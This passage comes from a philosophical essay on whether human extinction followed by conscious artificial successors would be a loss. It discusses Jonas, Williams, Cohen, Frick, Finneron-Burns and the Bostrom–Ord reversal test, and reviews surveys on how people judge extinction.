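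Arithmetic supports part of his argument. If *N* individuals each live for *L* years and their number stays constant, *N*/*L* new ones arrive every year. Twenty billion successors who each lived for 80 years would have 250 million newcomers a year, and a quarter of the population would be under twenty. If they lived for 10,000 years, there would be two million a year, and only one successor in five hundred would be under twenty. A population of immortals could have newcomers only by growing, and at 1 per cent a year it would be about 21,000 times as large after a thousand years.

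Societies can sometimes get the benefits of turnover without deaths. Term limits remove presidents from office, and an artificial successor could change its profession every century. Much of the rigidity Jonas worries about may come from ageing brains, so engineers could also try to build minds that stay curious. But a powerful old mind may keep others out even if it is curious. Pierre Azoulay and colleagues found in 2019 that when eminent life scientists died early, researchers who had not worked with them began to publish more in the dead scientists' fields.

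For Arendt, beginning mattered more than ending. Plough's *Editors' Picks* (2023) quotes her remark that people "are not born in order to die but in order to begin". Pommier (2016) finds that she and Jonas differ over how to preserve the human world. Jonas asks people to take responsibility for life, whereas Arendt looks to political action that breaks with life's natural cycle. Pommier thinks the two approaches complement each other. Arendt never fully explained how being born gives people the ability to begin something. It may come from arriving as a stranger in a place that others already run. If so, a successor who knew the whole of human history when it was activated would not fully be a newcomer, and engineers who wanted newcomers in Arendt's sense would have to let them start out without that knowledge.

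Jonas also argues that endless life would be bad for the person who lived it. Because a brain can store only so much, an immortal would either lose her past, and with it her identity, or live entirely in the past and have no real present. He admits that in old age he no longer understood the art of his time. The limit on brains does not apply to an artificial successor, since engineers could give it more storage. Losing memories also need not mean losing one's identity, since people forget most of their childhood without thinking that the child has died.

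The suffering that comes with mortality is a more serious problem for Jonas. He suspects that the misery in human history outweighs the happiness, but still thinks it good that the world contains feeling. His evidence is that hardly any amount of misery makes people want to stop living. But a patient in pain who wants to live usually wants a painkiller too. Her wish to live shows that she thinks her life worth having despite the pain, not that the pain adds anything to it. Jonas himself says that mortality is a blessing only at the end of a full life, so a child who dies of leukaemia bears the burden of mortality without the blessing. He also says that civilization has a duty to fight early death everywhere.

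### The reversal test

Sandel's *The Case against Perfection* (2007) is about parents who want to choose their children's genes. He worries more about the parents' desire for control than about the improved children. Parents who accept a child as it comes learn what he calls, following the theologian William May, "openness to the unbidden". He also expects people to be readier to help the unlucky if they see their own talents as luck. A successor that had chosen all its own traits would not have got any of them by luck, and might have little sympathy for one that had chosen badly. Sandel also argues that when we change our nature to fit the world, instead of changing the world, we give up power over it. Anders had made nearly the same complaint about the cadets in the centrifuge.

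All these arguments raise the suspicion that people praise their limits because they can't escape them, like the fox in the fable who decides that the grapes out of its reach must be sour. When anaesthetics came into use in the 1840s, the American obstetrician Charles Meigs still defended the pain of labour as healthy, and few doctors would agree with him now. Like the diagnosis of shame, this suspicion alone proves little. *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) offers a better way to pursue it, by asking defenders of the present state why they prefer it.

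They start from evidence that people tend to favour whatever they already have. In one study, researchers asked two groups of Californian electricity customers to choose among six combinations of price and reliability. One group already had a much more reliable supply than the other. In that group, 60.2 per cent wanted to keep their service and 5.7 per cent chose the other group's cheaper, less reliable one. In the second group, 58.3 per cent wanted to keep their service and 5.8 per cent chose the first group's.

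The test has five steps:

1. Take something that varies by degree, such as the length of human life, and a proposal to increase it.
2. Suppose someone thinks the increase would make things worse on the whole.
3. Ask her whether a decrease would make things better.
4. If she thinks a decrease would also make things worse, she is committed to saying that the present level is better than the levels on either side of it.
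5. Ask her why. If she can't give a good reason, she may be favouring the present level merely because it is the present one.

If *V*(*λ*) is how good things are when the level is *λ*, she is claiming that the present level *λ*₀ is a local maximum of *V*. If *V* is smooth, this requires *V*′(*λ*₀) = 0, which holds at only a few points on most curves. At every other point, a small change in one direction or the other would be an improvement, so it would be a remarkable coincidence if the present level were a local maximum.

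In one report, the President's Council on Bioethics, an American advisory body, almost applied this test to its own position. After expressing many doubts about longer lives, the council wondered whether people had already gone too far, since American life expectancy had risen by thirty years in a century. It then said that it would not want to reverse the increase, but denied that the present lifespan was ideal. Bostrom and Ord reply that if the council thinks both longer and shorter lives would be worse, it should give an argument for that view. They concede that Sandel may pass the test, because he seems to think that parents should have less influence over their children than they do now.

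People can also pass the test by arguing that evolution has already set a trait at about the right level. Our hearts are probably about the right size for our bodies, because animals with badly sized hearts died. This defence is weaker for mortality, since natural selection favours whatever spreads genes, whether or not it gives anyone a good life. Another defence is that the burden of making a change may outweigh its benefits. If everyone grew four inches taller, builders would have to raise the doorways and nobody would be better off. A change may also carry large risks, or produce a new person instead of benefiting an existing one.

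Bostrom and Ord add a second test to deal with such defences. In it, a poison in the water supply will slightly damage everybody's brain, and doctors can offset the damage with a permanent treatment that raises intelligence. Nearly everyone would accept the treatment. Years later the poison is about to disappear, so people will become more intelligent than they were originally. If it would be absurd to poison the water again to keep people as they are, the treatment would presumably have been worth having even without the poison. Bostrom and Ord suggest the same test for ageing. If doctors slowed ageing to make up for some danger that shortened lives, and the danger then went away, hardly anyone would take up smoking to get back to the old lifespan.

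These tests challenge anyone who thinks humans have exactly the right amount of fragility, but they are harder to apply to replacement. Bostrom and Ord say in a note that the verdict becomes less definite when a change is very large, and the change from a human being to a flawless immortal is about as large as possible. They also compare a radically enhanced adult with a child who grows up, but humans who are replaced do not grow into their successors. Clarke (2016) argues that there is another way to meet Bostrom and Ord's demand for a reason, and that the test is useful in fewer circumstances than they think.

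A defender of fragility can also accept the tests and argue that life may improve as people become safer, then suddenly get much worse at the last step, when nothing can go wrong. The best level of vulnerability would then be low but above zero. This view is consistent, and Nussbaum's argument about love gives it some support. But it implies that it would be better to be far less fragile than we are, and it would favour artificial successors over us if engineers could build such beings more easily than they could repair us.

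Our ignorance of what such beings would enjoy also counts in their favour. Bostrom and Ord imagine a tribe of *Australopithecus*, an early relative of humans, debating whether to become as intelligent as modern people. The tribe could not have foreseen literature, music or jokes. Successors might have goods that we also can't picture, and a list of what they lack would leave these out. They might have unimaginable miseries too, so our ignorance should make both sides more cautious.

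### When every problem is solved

In *Deep Utopia* (2024) Bostrom asks what would be worth doing in a world with no practical problems left. Paid work would disappear first, because machines would do it better. Much of what people do in their free time would then lose its usual point. People would have little reason to exercise for their health if a pill kept everyone fit, or to study for an exam if a device could put the knowledge into their heads.

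Bostrom thinks a good deal would remain. People could still feel pleasure, appreciate beauty and do things for their own sake. They could set themselves artificial purposes, as golfers do when they agree to move the ball with a club instead of carrying it to the hole. Other people and traditions could also give them tasks that no machine could do for them. If a woman has promised her grandmother to sing at her funeral, a better singer can't keep the promise for her.

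Artificial purposes could restore some of the goods that seem to need danger. A successor with a stored copy of its mind could delete the copy before climbing a mountain, so that a fall would kill it. But a climber who creates danger on purpose is more like a gambler than a rescuer. In the solved world, few people would urgently need help, so anyone who wanted to be needed in that way would have very little to do. This would be a real loss for would-be rescuers, but hardly one for the people who would otherwise have needed rescuing.

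Humans would suffer this loss too, even without building successors, if they went on curing diseases and preventing accidents until they reached the solved world. Someone who opposes perfect successors because nobody in their world would need help should therefore also hope that medicine never completely succeeds. Very few opponents of replacement say this. If they would welcome a human world without disease or accidents, they must have another reason for objecting to a world of successors.

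### Successors with designed flaws

Shiller has said that if some flaws make a life better, designers could build them in. Suppose they build successors who are conscious, start out ignorant and learn by making mistakes. These successors fall in love with others who may leave them, and they die at about eighty. Engineers made the first generation, but later ones are born to parents and get their traits by chance, so nobody chooses what they will be like. They have almost everything that Nussbaum, Williams, Jonas and Sandel want to protect. Would anything be lost if humans died out and left the Earth to them?

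Someone who answers no was worried about losing fragility and should accept replacement by successors of the right kind. Someone who still sees a loss must also care about something else, perhaps the humanity that already exists. Another useful comparison is a case in which people now alive are cured of ageing and error and nobody replaces them.

| | Fragile | Flawless |
|---|---|---|
| Human | Humans as they are | Present-day humans, cured of their flaws |
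| Artificial | Successors with designed flaws | Flawless conscious successors |

A person who regrets moving from the left column to the right thinks that flaws contribute something. One who regrets moving from the upper row to the lower thinks that it matters whether the beings are human. Many people would probably be delighted if doctors cured their parents of ageing, and appalled if their parents were replaced by machines who age just as they do. For these people, flaws explain little of the loss. Others may regret both moves, and the combined loss may differ from the sum of the two, because the value of a flaw can depend on its history. For example, a scar can be precious to someone because of how she got it, even if an identical mark from the factory would mean nothing to her.

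One objection is that designed flaws are fake. If the fragile successors can switch off their mortality whenever they like, dying at eighty is only a custom among them. If they can't, their designers have condemned them to dementia and grief that would have been easy to prevent, and most of us would be horrified by a surgeon who did this to a healthy baby. Human parents also have children who will die, but they can't make immortal ones.

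The designers could answer by leaving out dementia and keeping only fallibility, ignorance and a natural end. They would then be choosing flaws that improve a life, which are closer to useful features. A fragile successor's grief for her dead husband would also be as real as ours. She might be furious with the engineers who made him mortal, but she would not miss him any less. So the charge of fakery doesn't support the claim that only humans can have the goods that depend on vulnerability. It does show that anyone who deliberately creates vulnerable beings has to justify the suffering of those beings, and that anyone who defends fragility has to justify refusing to reduce ours.

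### Whether Anders can appeal to proper humans

If fragility does not set humans apart, Bellafiore's phrase "proper humans" must mean something else, and Anders's early work makes it hard to say what. C.H. Beck's *The Alienation of Man* dates the main texts to 1929–30 and 1936. Anders later called his approach a "negative anthropology" because it describes humans by what they lack. Unlike animals, people have no surroundings that suit them, so, as Bolin explains, they have to imagine things that are not there. Anders traces language, tool-making and even lying to this ability. Grelz quotes his conclusion that "artificiality is the nature of man and his essence is instability".

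On this view, there seems to be no standard by which some humans are proper and others are not. A bigger problem for opponents of replacement is that beings who are artificial by nature might see an artificial successor as the next thing to make of themselves. The young Anders also saw little glory in the human condition. He called human freedom a pathology because being free means being tied to nothing in particular, and he thought any essence people invented for themselves would leave them just as estranged from the world.

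Anders faced a similar difficulty about worlds. If every human world is artificial, it is hard to see how one could be false. According to Bolin, Anders answered that a false world consists entirely of things that belong to others and are unavailable to the person living in it. A factory worker lives in such a world because he has no say over it, whether its contents are natural or artificial. Anders can call this world false without relying on a human essence, because he compares what people have made with their share in making it.

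The best reply on Anders's behalf would treat "proper humans" in the same way. Proper humans, on this reading, are people who can still take part in deciding what they and their world will become, whatever their bodies, lifespans or weaknesses. Dehumanization then means losing that openness, as his preface to the 1980 volume suggested. A successor that engineers had finished down to the last detail, with every need matched to its surroundings, would have more in common with Anders's animal than with a human being. It would have no reason to imagine anything different. Anders would need to defend the unfinished state that makes people imagine and change things, but not the weakness and mistakes that often come with it.

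A critic could say that if people are free to remake themselves, they are free to turn themselves into something finished. Anders could reply with John Stuart Mill's argument that the principle of freedom does not let a person sell himself into slavery, because he would be using his freedom to give up all his later freedom. The same reasoning counts against a generation that fixes the nature of all later ones, but not against one that changes itself and leaves its descendants able to change again.

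The reply is therefore an objection to a successor that has nothing left to become, and to humans whom machines have fitted for a single task. It gives no reason to prefer humans to artificial beings who are conscious, disagree with one another and don't know what they will make of themselves. The early Anders described human nature only as artificial and unstable, and such beings would be both.

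## Whether humanity matters for its own sake

Someone who would regret being replaced even by successors with designed flaws must care about humanity itself, and not only about the good things in human lives. In *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, Mogensen contrasts this attitude with the more familiar view of some philosophers, who want to prevent extinction because so many happy people could live in the future. Others think we should conserve valuable things that already exist, including humanity. This gives them a reason to object even to conscious successors who would have the happy lives in our place.

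### Loyalty to one's own kind

In *The Human Prejudice*, a late lecture, Bernard Williams (2006) defended a preference for humans against Peter Singer. *Science and Speciesism* explains that Singer holds we should give comparable interests equal weight, whatever the species of the beings that have them. He judges whether killing a being is wrong by that being's own traits, such as self-awareness and rationality. In his view, "she's one of us" is no better a reason when "us" means our species than when it means our race. By this standard, a conscious successor with a richer mental life than ours would have at least as strong a claim to live as we do.

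Williams's reply runs roughly as follows.

1. The universe has no point of view, so nothing is important absolutely, whether it is human beings or happiness.
2. Things can only be important to someone, and the people having this discussion are human.
3. Human beings are important to us simply as human beings. If we hear that people can't get out of a burning building, we send help without asking how clever they are.
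4. This concern is a kind of loyalty, and it needs no further reason behind it.
5. So we may side with humanity, even against beings who are better than us by some universal standard.

The first premise counts against Singer as well as human vanity. If he thinks self-awareness matters and species does not, he has to explain why. He might say that the world is better with more self-awareness in it, but Williams thinks this relies on the cosmic point of view again. Or he might say that we care about self-awareness, but we also care about human beings.

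Singer himself answers that suffering matters. Williams imagines taking on all the suffering in the world at once, as the impartial observer of utilitarian theory supposedly does. He thinks anyone who managed it for a few seconds would want to annihilate the planet. But his observer takes on only suffering. One who also took on all the happiness might want the planet to continue, and might want happier beings to live on it.

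At the end of the lecture, Williams imagines something close to replacement. Benevolent, reasonable aliens who have run peaceful societies for much longer than we have arrive and offer to rid us painlessly of our prejudices and some of our cultural peculiarities. Some humans collaborate on principle, while others resist under the banner "Defend humanity". Williams then supposes that the aliens study our history and conclude that this part of the universe will never improve until we are gone. He doesn't see how the collaborators could be sure that their own reluctance was not one more prejudice. He says the only question left at that point is "Which side are you on?"

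A racist could ask the same question. Williams answers that racists who had to justify themselves seldom relied on race alone. They made up claims about intelligence or character, whereas "it's a human being" works as a reason without such support. According to Grau, who defends Williams in *A Sensible Speciesism?*, Julian Savulescu objects that Williams underestimates the similarity with racism and ignores how arbitrary species membership is.

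Williams also points out that animals cannot argue with us, so the only question about them is how we should treat them, whereas a white man who thinks this is the only question about black people is prejudiced. This contrast may hold for cows, but it fails for conscious successors, who could argue with us as well as the aliens could. They could also be loyal to their own kind, and by Williams's reasoning they would be as entitled to that loyalty as we are to ours. So his argument defends humans who resist replacement against the charge of prejudice, but an impartial judge could not use it to decide who should have the Earth.

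The burning building argument is also about protecting people, and the people in the building already exist. If everyone peacefully stopped having children, nobody would need rescuing. A man can be devoted to his family without thinking he must have children to carry on the family name.

Elizabeth Finneron-Burns builds on Williams in *‘Humanity’*. She argues that anyone who would mind being replaced by conscious machines that carried on our reason and art has to explain why human bodies matter. She suggests they matter because of the kinship we feel with our own species. She therefore defines humanity as human bodies together with reason, culture and flourishing, so humanity would end if machines replaced us or if a virus left everyone alive but unable to reason.

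She concludes that a future with intelligent life but no humans is no better than human extinction. Kinship doesn't support such a strong conclusion. A woman might be heartbroken if strangers took over her family's farm and still prefer that to a flood that left nothing behind. Similarly, someone who opposes replacement can prefer conscious successors to a barren Earth, and humans to both.

### Keeping what already exists

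The philosopher G. A. Cohen, a Marxist, thought that conservatives were right about one thing. Cohen (2011), in *Rescuing conservatism*, defends "a bias in favour of retaining what is of value", even when something more valuable could take its place. Most people would be appalled by a curator who burned a Rembrandt to make room for a slightly better painting. Applied to humanity, the argument is:

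1. A person can value something as the particular thing it is, and not merely for the amount of value in it.
2. Someone who values a thing in this way has a reason to keep it, even if a better thing could replace it.
3. It is appropriate to value humanity in this way.
4. So we have a reason to keep humanity, even if better successors could replace it.

Cohen distinguishes this from valuing something because of its special relation to oneself, as a mother values her son's first drawing. A stranger has no such reason to keep the drawing, but might have a reason to save the Rembrandt. If humanity is like the Rembrandt, even Williams's aliens should regret its end. In this respect Cohen's argument could establish more than the argument from loyalty.

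A defender of replacement can try to explain the Rembrandt case without a bias toward existing things. Sass (2021), in *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism*, argues that many of Cohen's cases make sense if a thing's historical significance is part of its value. The old painting would then be worth more than its replacement, and someone who always seeks the most value would keep it. The two explanations might lead to different choices if we had to destroy one old painting to save two others, but as far as we know there is only one humanity, so we would not face that choice in its case.

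Whether either account justifies keeping humans depends on how strong a reason it gives. In the earlier example, humans had a total welfare of 50 billion and their successors 160 billion. If humanity's history is worth *H* billion in the same units, keeping humans is better only if *H* is greater than 110. If we instead treat Cohen's bias as a factor *k* that multiplies the value of what exists, humans should stay only if 50*k* > 160, which means *k* > 3.2. Both thresholds would rise if engineers could fit more happy minds into the same space.

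Cohen declined to give such a figure. *The Truth in Conservatism* (Harry 2007) quotes an earlier version of the paper, in which Cohen asks readers not to expect him to say how far we should honour this truth when it conflicts with others. The bias is not absolute, as the review of *Finding Oneself in the Other* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews also notes, so a sufficiently good successor would outweigh it.

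The bias also protects whatever happens to exist. Once there are conscious successors, it gives us a reason to keep both them and ourselves, and so favours coexistence. If the successors accepted Cohen's view, they could also refuse to make way for something better. Shiller's principle, by contrast, seems to require each kind of successor to step aside as soon as a much better one is possible. Cohen's view can stop this series of replacements, but a defender of replacement will ask why it should stop with us and not with the next kind.

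One answer is that only existing things can lose something. In *Conservatisms about the Valuable*, Nebel (2021) distinguishes three explanations of the conservative intuition. The first appeals to the fact that a thing exists, the second to people's attitudes towards it, and the third, which he calls object-affecting conservatism, to how our choices affect the thing itself. Nebel prefers the third. If he is right, burning the Rembrandt affects the Rembrandt, while declining to paint a better picture affects no picture. Likewise, ending humanity would affect humanity, whereas successors who never exist would lose nothing.

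### Value that doesn't call for more

Johann Frick gives a reason for wanting humanity to survive that doesn't depend on how many people are happy. Frick (2017), in *On the survival of humanity*, appeals to humanity's final value, meaning its value for its own sake. In outline:

1. Humanity has final value because of its capacities for language, rational thought, morality, art and a sense of history.
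2. The right response to something with final value is to cherish and protect it, and this doesn't commit us to wanting more things of the same kind.
3. Humanity can last only if new people go on being born.
4. So we have a reason to ensure that humanity survives and flourishes, but this is not a reason to create as many happy people as possible.

Finneron-Burns reports that Frick is answering people who want humanity to survive only because its survival adds happy lives. If they are right, it would make no difference whether trillions of people lived all at once before extinction or were spread over a long history. Frick thinks a reason to prolong humanity is not a reason to make it more numerous.

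The successors' total exceeds ours by 110 billion, and 80 billion of that comes from there being more of them. If cherishing what has final value is our only reason to want a future, these extra lives give us no reason to build successors. Frick's argument thus addresses a problem that Cohen's leaves open, which is that a limited bias can always be outweighed by large enough numbers. But once the successors exist, their interests count like anyone else's.

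Finneron-Burns objects that the second premise is true of the Great Sphinx of Giza but not of humanity. We can preserve the Sphinx without wanting more sphinxes, because the Sphinx lasts. Humans die, so if we cherished them without creating any more, humanity would end. She thinks humanity is more like a forest, which people can preserve without planting other forests as long as they plant new trees. Frick told her that he does not mean to allow extinction, and her comparison gives him a good way to express this, because planting new trees keeps the same forest going.

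Replacement raises a harder question about the first premise, since the conscious successors could have all the capacities Frick lists. If humanity's value lies in those capacities, that value will survive us. Frick could reply that humanity is valuable because of its capacities, but that other things with the same capacities don't necessarily share this value. Similarly, a painting may be valuable because of its composition, yet a perfect copy doesn't have the value of the original. This is very close to Cohen's claim about valuing particular things.

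Frick also imagines humans who live in separate generations, each unaware of the ones before it. The species would survive, he says, but much of what we mean by "humanity" would be gone. Conscious successors who remembered human history would have a continuity with the past that these humans lack. So if memory is a large part of what Frick values, such successors might preserve more of humanity than these humans would.

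Jonas made the survival of humanity a duty. Grelz quotes his imperative to act so that the effects of our actions are "compatible with the permanence of genuine human life". Like Anders, Jonas worried both that humans would die out and that they would lose their humanity. Grelz reports that before Jonas published his *Philosophical Essays* in 1974, he wrote to Anders to apologise for coming too close to Anders's arguments. Anders replied that he was proud of Jonas, as a son is proud of his father.

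In *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979) Jonas argues that one person may have a right to choose death but humanity has no right to commit suicide. His reasoning can be put like this:

1. Human beings can take responsibility for what they do, and as far as we know nothing else can.
2. Beings who can take responsibility have a duty to ensure that responsible beings go on existing.
3. If humans disappeared, there would be no responsible beings.
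4. So humans have a duty to ensure that humanity doesn't disappear.

The second premise is questionable. People who make promises have a duty to keep them, but not to ensure that somebody will always be there to make promises. If nobody existed, no duty would go unfulfilled. The third premise would be false if the conscious successors could act on moral reasons. Jonas's duty might then be a reason to build them before something killed us.

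Jonas might reply that the lives of artificial successors would not be genuinely human. He rejected the utopian idea that true human beings will appear only in a perfect future, and thought they had been here all along, with their greatness and pettiness. This is a good reply to someone who wants to replace us with perfect beings, but a weaker one if the successors could be as great and as petty as we are.

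### How humans disappear

All four arguments imply that the end of humanity is regrettable even if nobody suffers. Torres (2025) calls such positions "further-loss views" in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*. They contrast with "equivalence views", on which only the process of going extinct is bad, and with "pro-extinctionist views", on which being extinct would be better.

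In "What's Wrong with Human Extinction?" (2017), Finneron-Burns uses T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, which holds, roughly, that an act is wrong if someone could reasonably reject any set of rules that allowed it. She considers four objections to extinction: it would prevent many happy people from being born, end rational life and civilization, cause existing people pain or early death, and traumatise them. People who never exist can't reject a rule, and neither can a civilization, because it isn't a person, so she thinks only pain, death and trauma can make extinction wrong.

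Her principles give different verdicts on three ways for successors to take over.

| | Killing | Coercion by a few | Voluntary dying out |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happens | Successors or their makers kill everyone | A small group secretly sterilises everyone | All humans freely decide not to have children |
| Early deaths | Yes | No | No |
| Choice about having children | Lost | Lost | Kept |
| Grief or despair | Likely, if people know what is coming | Likely | Possible |
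| Humanity ends | Yes | Yes | Yes |

On this account, killing is clearly wrong because every victim could object. Forcing people not to have children is also wrong, even if nobody dies early, because those who want children could reject a rule that let a small group take that choice from them. If everyone freely chooses to let humanity die out, it is hard to see who could object.

But voluntary extinction is harder to arrange than the table suggests, even if everyone who could have children agrees. If the population shrinks over several generations, as Shiller proposes, the last children will grow up in emptying towns without having agreed to it. They could suffer the loss of purpose that Scheffler predicts.

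If successors could spare those children that loss, someone who accepts Finneron-Burns's principles might conclude that a kind and voluntary replacement wrongs nobody. Someone who still regrets the replacement needs an argument like Williams's, Cohen's or Frick's, but doesn't have to accuse anyone of wrongdoing. Similarly, if a mountain village empties because its young people prefer the city, they have every right to leave, and it can still be sad that nobody lives there any more.

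### Change without a last human

If humanity gradually changes into something else, there need not be a last human. Languages can also end with or without a last speaker. Dalmatian, once spoken along the Adriatic coast, died with its last speaker in 1898. Latin changed into French, Spanish and Italian while parents and children in every generation could still understand each other, and nobody can say when its last native speaker died.

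Let *V*(*k*) be how good things are in generation *k*, by a single impartial measure, with the present generation as 0 and the last as *n*. Then

*V*(*n*) − *V*(0) = Σ [*V*(*k* + 1) − *V*(*k*)],

where the sum runs from *k* = 0 to *n* − 1. If no step makes things worse, the whole series can't make things worse either. Someone who thinks the outcome is impartially worse must accept that at least one generation did some damage, even if nobody can tell which. This is quite possible, since a cliff that loses a centimetre a year will be a metre further back after a century.

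Partiality allows another answer. Let *Vᵢ*(*k*) be how good generation *k*'s situation is from the standpoint of generation *i*. Every generation could prefer its children's situation to its own, so that *Vₖ*(*k* + 1) > *Vₖ*(*k*), while the first prefers its own situation to that of the last, so that *V*₀(*n*) < *V*₀(0). These judgements are consistent because different people make them. There is then a loss from the standpoint of the first generation, which won't live to see it, but the loss doesn't occur at any particular point in the series. For example, a woman may be sorry that her great-grandchildren won't speak her language, even though they are content with theirs.

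Williams's and Cohen's arguments seem weaker here than against the conscious successors, because each generation can be loyal to its own children and nobody destroys a valuable thing to replace it with another. Frick's forest could slowly turn from oak to pine as its keepers replaced the dead trees, and they might think of it as the same forest throughout. Jonas could still object if the descendants were no longer capable of responsibility.

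If humans gradually changed into beings exactly like the conscious successors, an opponent who objected only to sudden replacement would have to say that the loss lies in the break between humans and what follows. A defender of replacement could then offer to go more slowly. An opponent who would still refuse must object to the outcome, and has to explain why it is bad that our descendants would differ from us but not bad that we differ from our own ancestors.

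### What our ancestors could have said

If members of *Homo erectus* had been able to argue, they could have defended keeping their kind unchanged by appealing to loyalty and to the value of what already existed. If they had somehow succeeded, we would not be here. This would refute partiality if partiality were a way of knowing what is best for the universe, but Williams denies that there is any way to know that. Our ancestors' loyalty would still have been a reason for them, and our gladness that they didn't prevent us also reflects partiality toward our own kind.

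The Neanderthals are a closer parallel to humans facing replacement. They disappeared about 40,000 years ago, after modern humans spread into Europe, though some of their genes survive in us. Williams remarks that other hominid species have disappeared, "probably with our assistance". A Neanderthal mother had reason to resist the newcomers, even though their descendants would one day discover penicillin. Few of us now wish that her side had won, but that doesn't show that she had nothing to lose.

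The philosopher Toby Handfield argues that the main reasons to prolong our species are partial ones, arising from the attachments and projects of its last few generations. There may be impartial reasons as well, but he expects them eventually to favour ending the species sooner. Our descendants would face a conflict, possibly a tragic one, between a partial duty to live on and an impartial duty to die out. Conscious successors with much better lives than ours could make that conflict arise sooner.

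Partiality also leaves open how much better a successor would have to be. The view that no successor is ever good enough is hard to maintain in extreme cases. Finneron-Burns imagines a catastrophe that leaves perhaps one man and one woman, who can feed themselves and have children but can't rebuild the population. She suspects that most of us would ask what the point was. If keeping that line of humans going meant giving up a civilization of conscious successors, many people who oppose replacement today would probably accept replacement in that case. They would still have to decide what to do if a thousand humans were left, or a billion.

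### What people say when asked

Surveys can't show that humanity's end would be a loss, but they are relevant to Williams's argument, which depends on what matters to human beings. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) first asked 183 Americans about human extinction, and 78 per cent judged it bad. They then adapted Parfit's comparison of peace with two wars. Participants ranked three outcomes: no catastrophe, one that kills 80 per cent of people, and one that kills everyone. Those who ranked them in that order, from best to worst, then said whether the first difference or the second was greater. The study counted participants as finding extinction "uniquely bad" if they chose the second, between 80 and 100 per cent.

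Each participant saw one of five versions. The table gives the share who found extinction uniquely bad, counting only those who ranked the outcomes in the expected order.

| Version | British public | American public | Oxford students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control: the catastrophe kills people | 23% | 19% | 37% |
| Animals: it kills zebras | 44% | 35% | – |
| Sterilization: it leaves people unable to have children | 47% | 29% | – |
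| Salience: a note asks people to consider the long term | 50% | 39% | – |
| Utopia: survivors' descendants have a very long and much better future | 77% | 67% | 77% |
| Participants in all versions | 1,251 | 855 | 196 |

In the control version, most people were more struck by the first four-fifths of the deaths than by the end of the species. Schubert and colleagues conclude that people focus on the victims and neglect the long term. British responses to the sterilization version fit this explanation, but in the American sample the difference from the control version was not statistically significant. In a separate survey, people who work to reduce existential risk did find extinction uniquely bad.

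None of these versions tested replacement by AI. In the utopia version, participants also read that if everyone died, all human knowledge and culture would be lost for ever, so we can't tell from their answers whether they minded losing the humans themselves or the happiness and culture. Describing a wonderful future had a large effect on their answers, which suggests that how good the future would be mattered a great deal to them, and conscious successors might have a future that good.

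Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, asked what people would think if humans went extinct within a century. Among 185 Americans, 69 per cent said it would be bad, 7 per cent good and 25 per cent neither. In a Chinese sample of 143, the figures were 70, 9 and 21 per cent. Most participants had imagined a catastrophe with a lot of suffering, but on average they thought extinction would be bad even without it. One of the reasons they endorsed most strongly was the loss of all human progress, which successors who remembered us might prevent. Coleman and colleagues studied extinction in general rather than any particular cause, so these answers don't settle how people would judge replacement.

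Polls about AI come closer to the subject but cover different questions. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports that 27 per cent of 3,008 registered American voters, polled between 29 May and 3 June 2026, thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6 per cent named AI as one of their two top issues. This measures how likely people think extinction is, not whether they think successors could make up for it. In another American poll, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, asked people to rate reasons for not developing it. The institute lists "replacement" and "extinction" among the top reasons, but people who fear replacement may be picturing a massacre, or machines that feel nothing.

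A better survey would tell three groups that humans had died out peacefully and by choice, and vary only what came next. The first group would read that nothing followed, the second that unconscious machines did, and the third that we were succeeded by conscious beings who remembered us and had better lives than ours. A fourth group would read that humans had lived on as they are now. If the third group rated its future as highly as the fourth did, people's dread of extinction would have little to do with humanity in particular.
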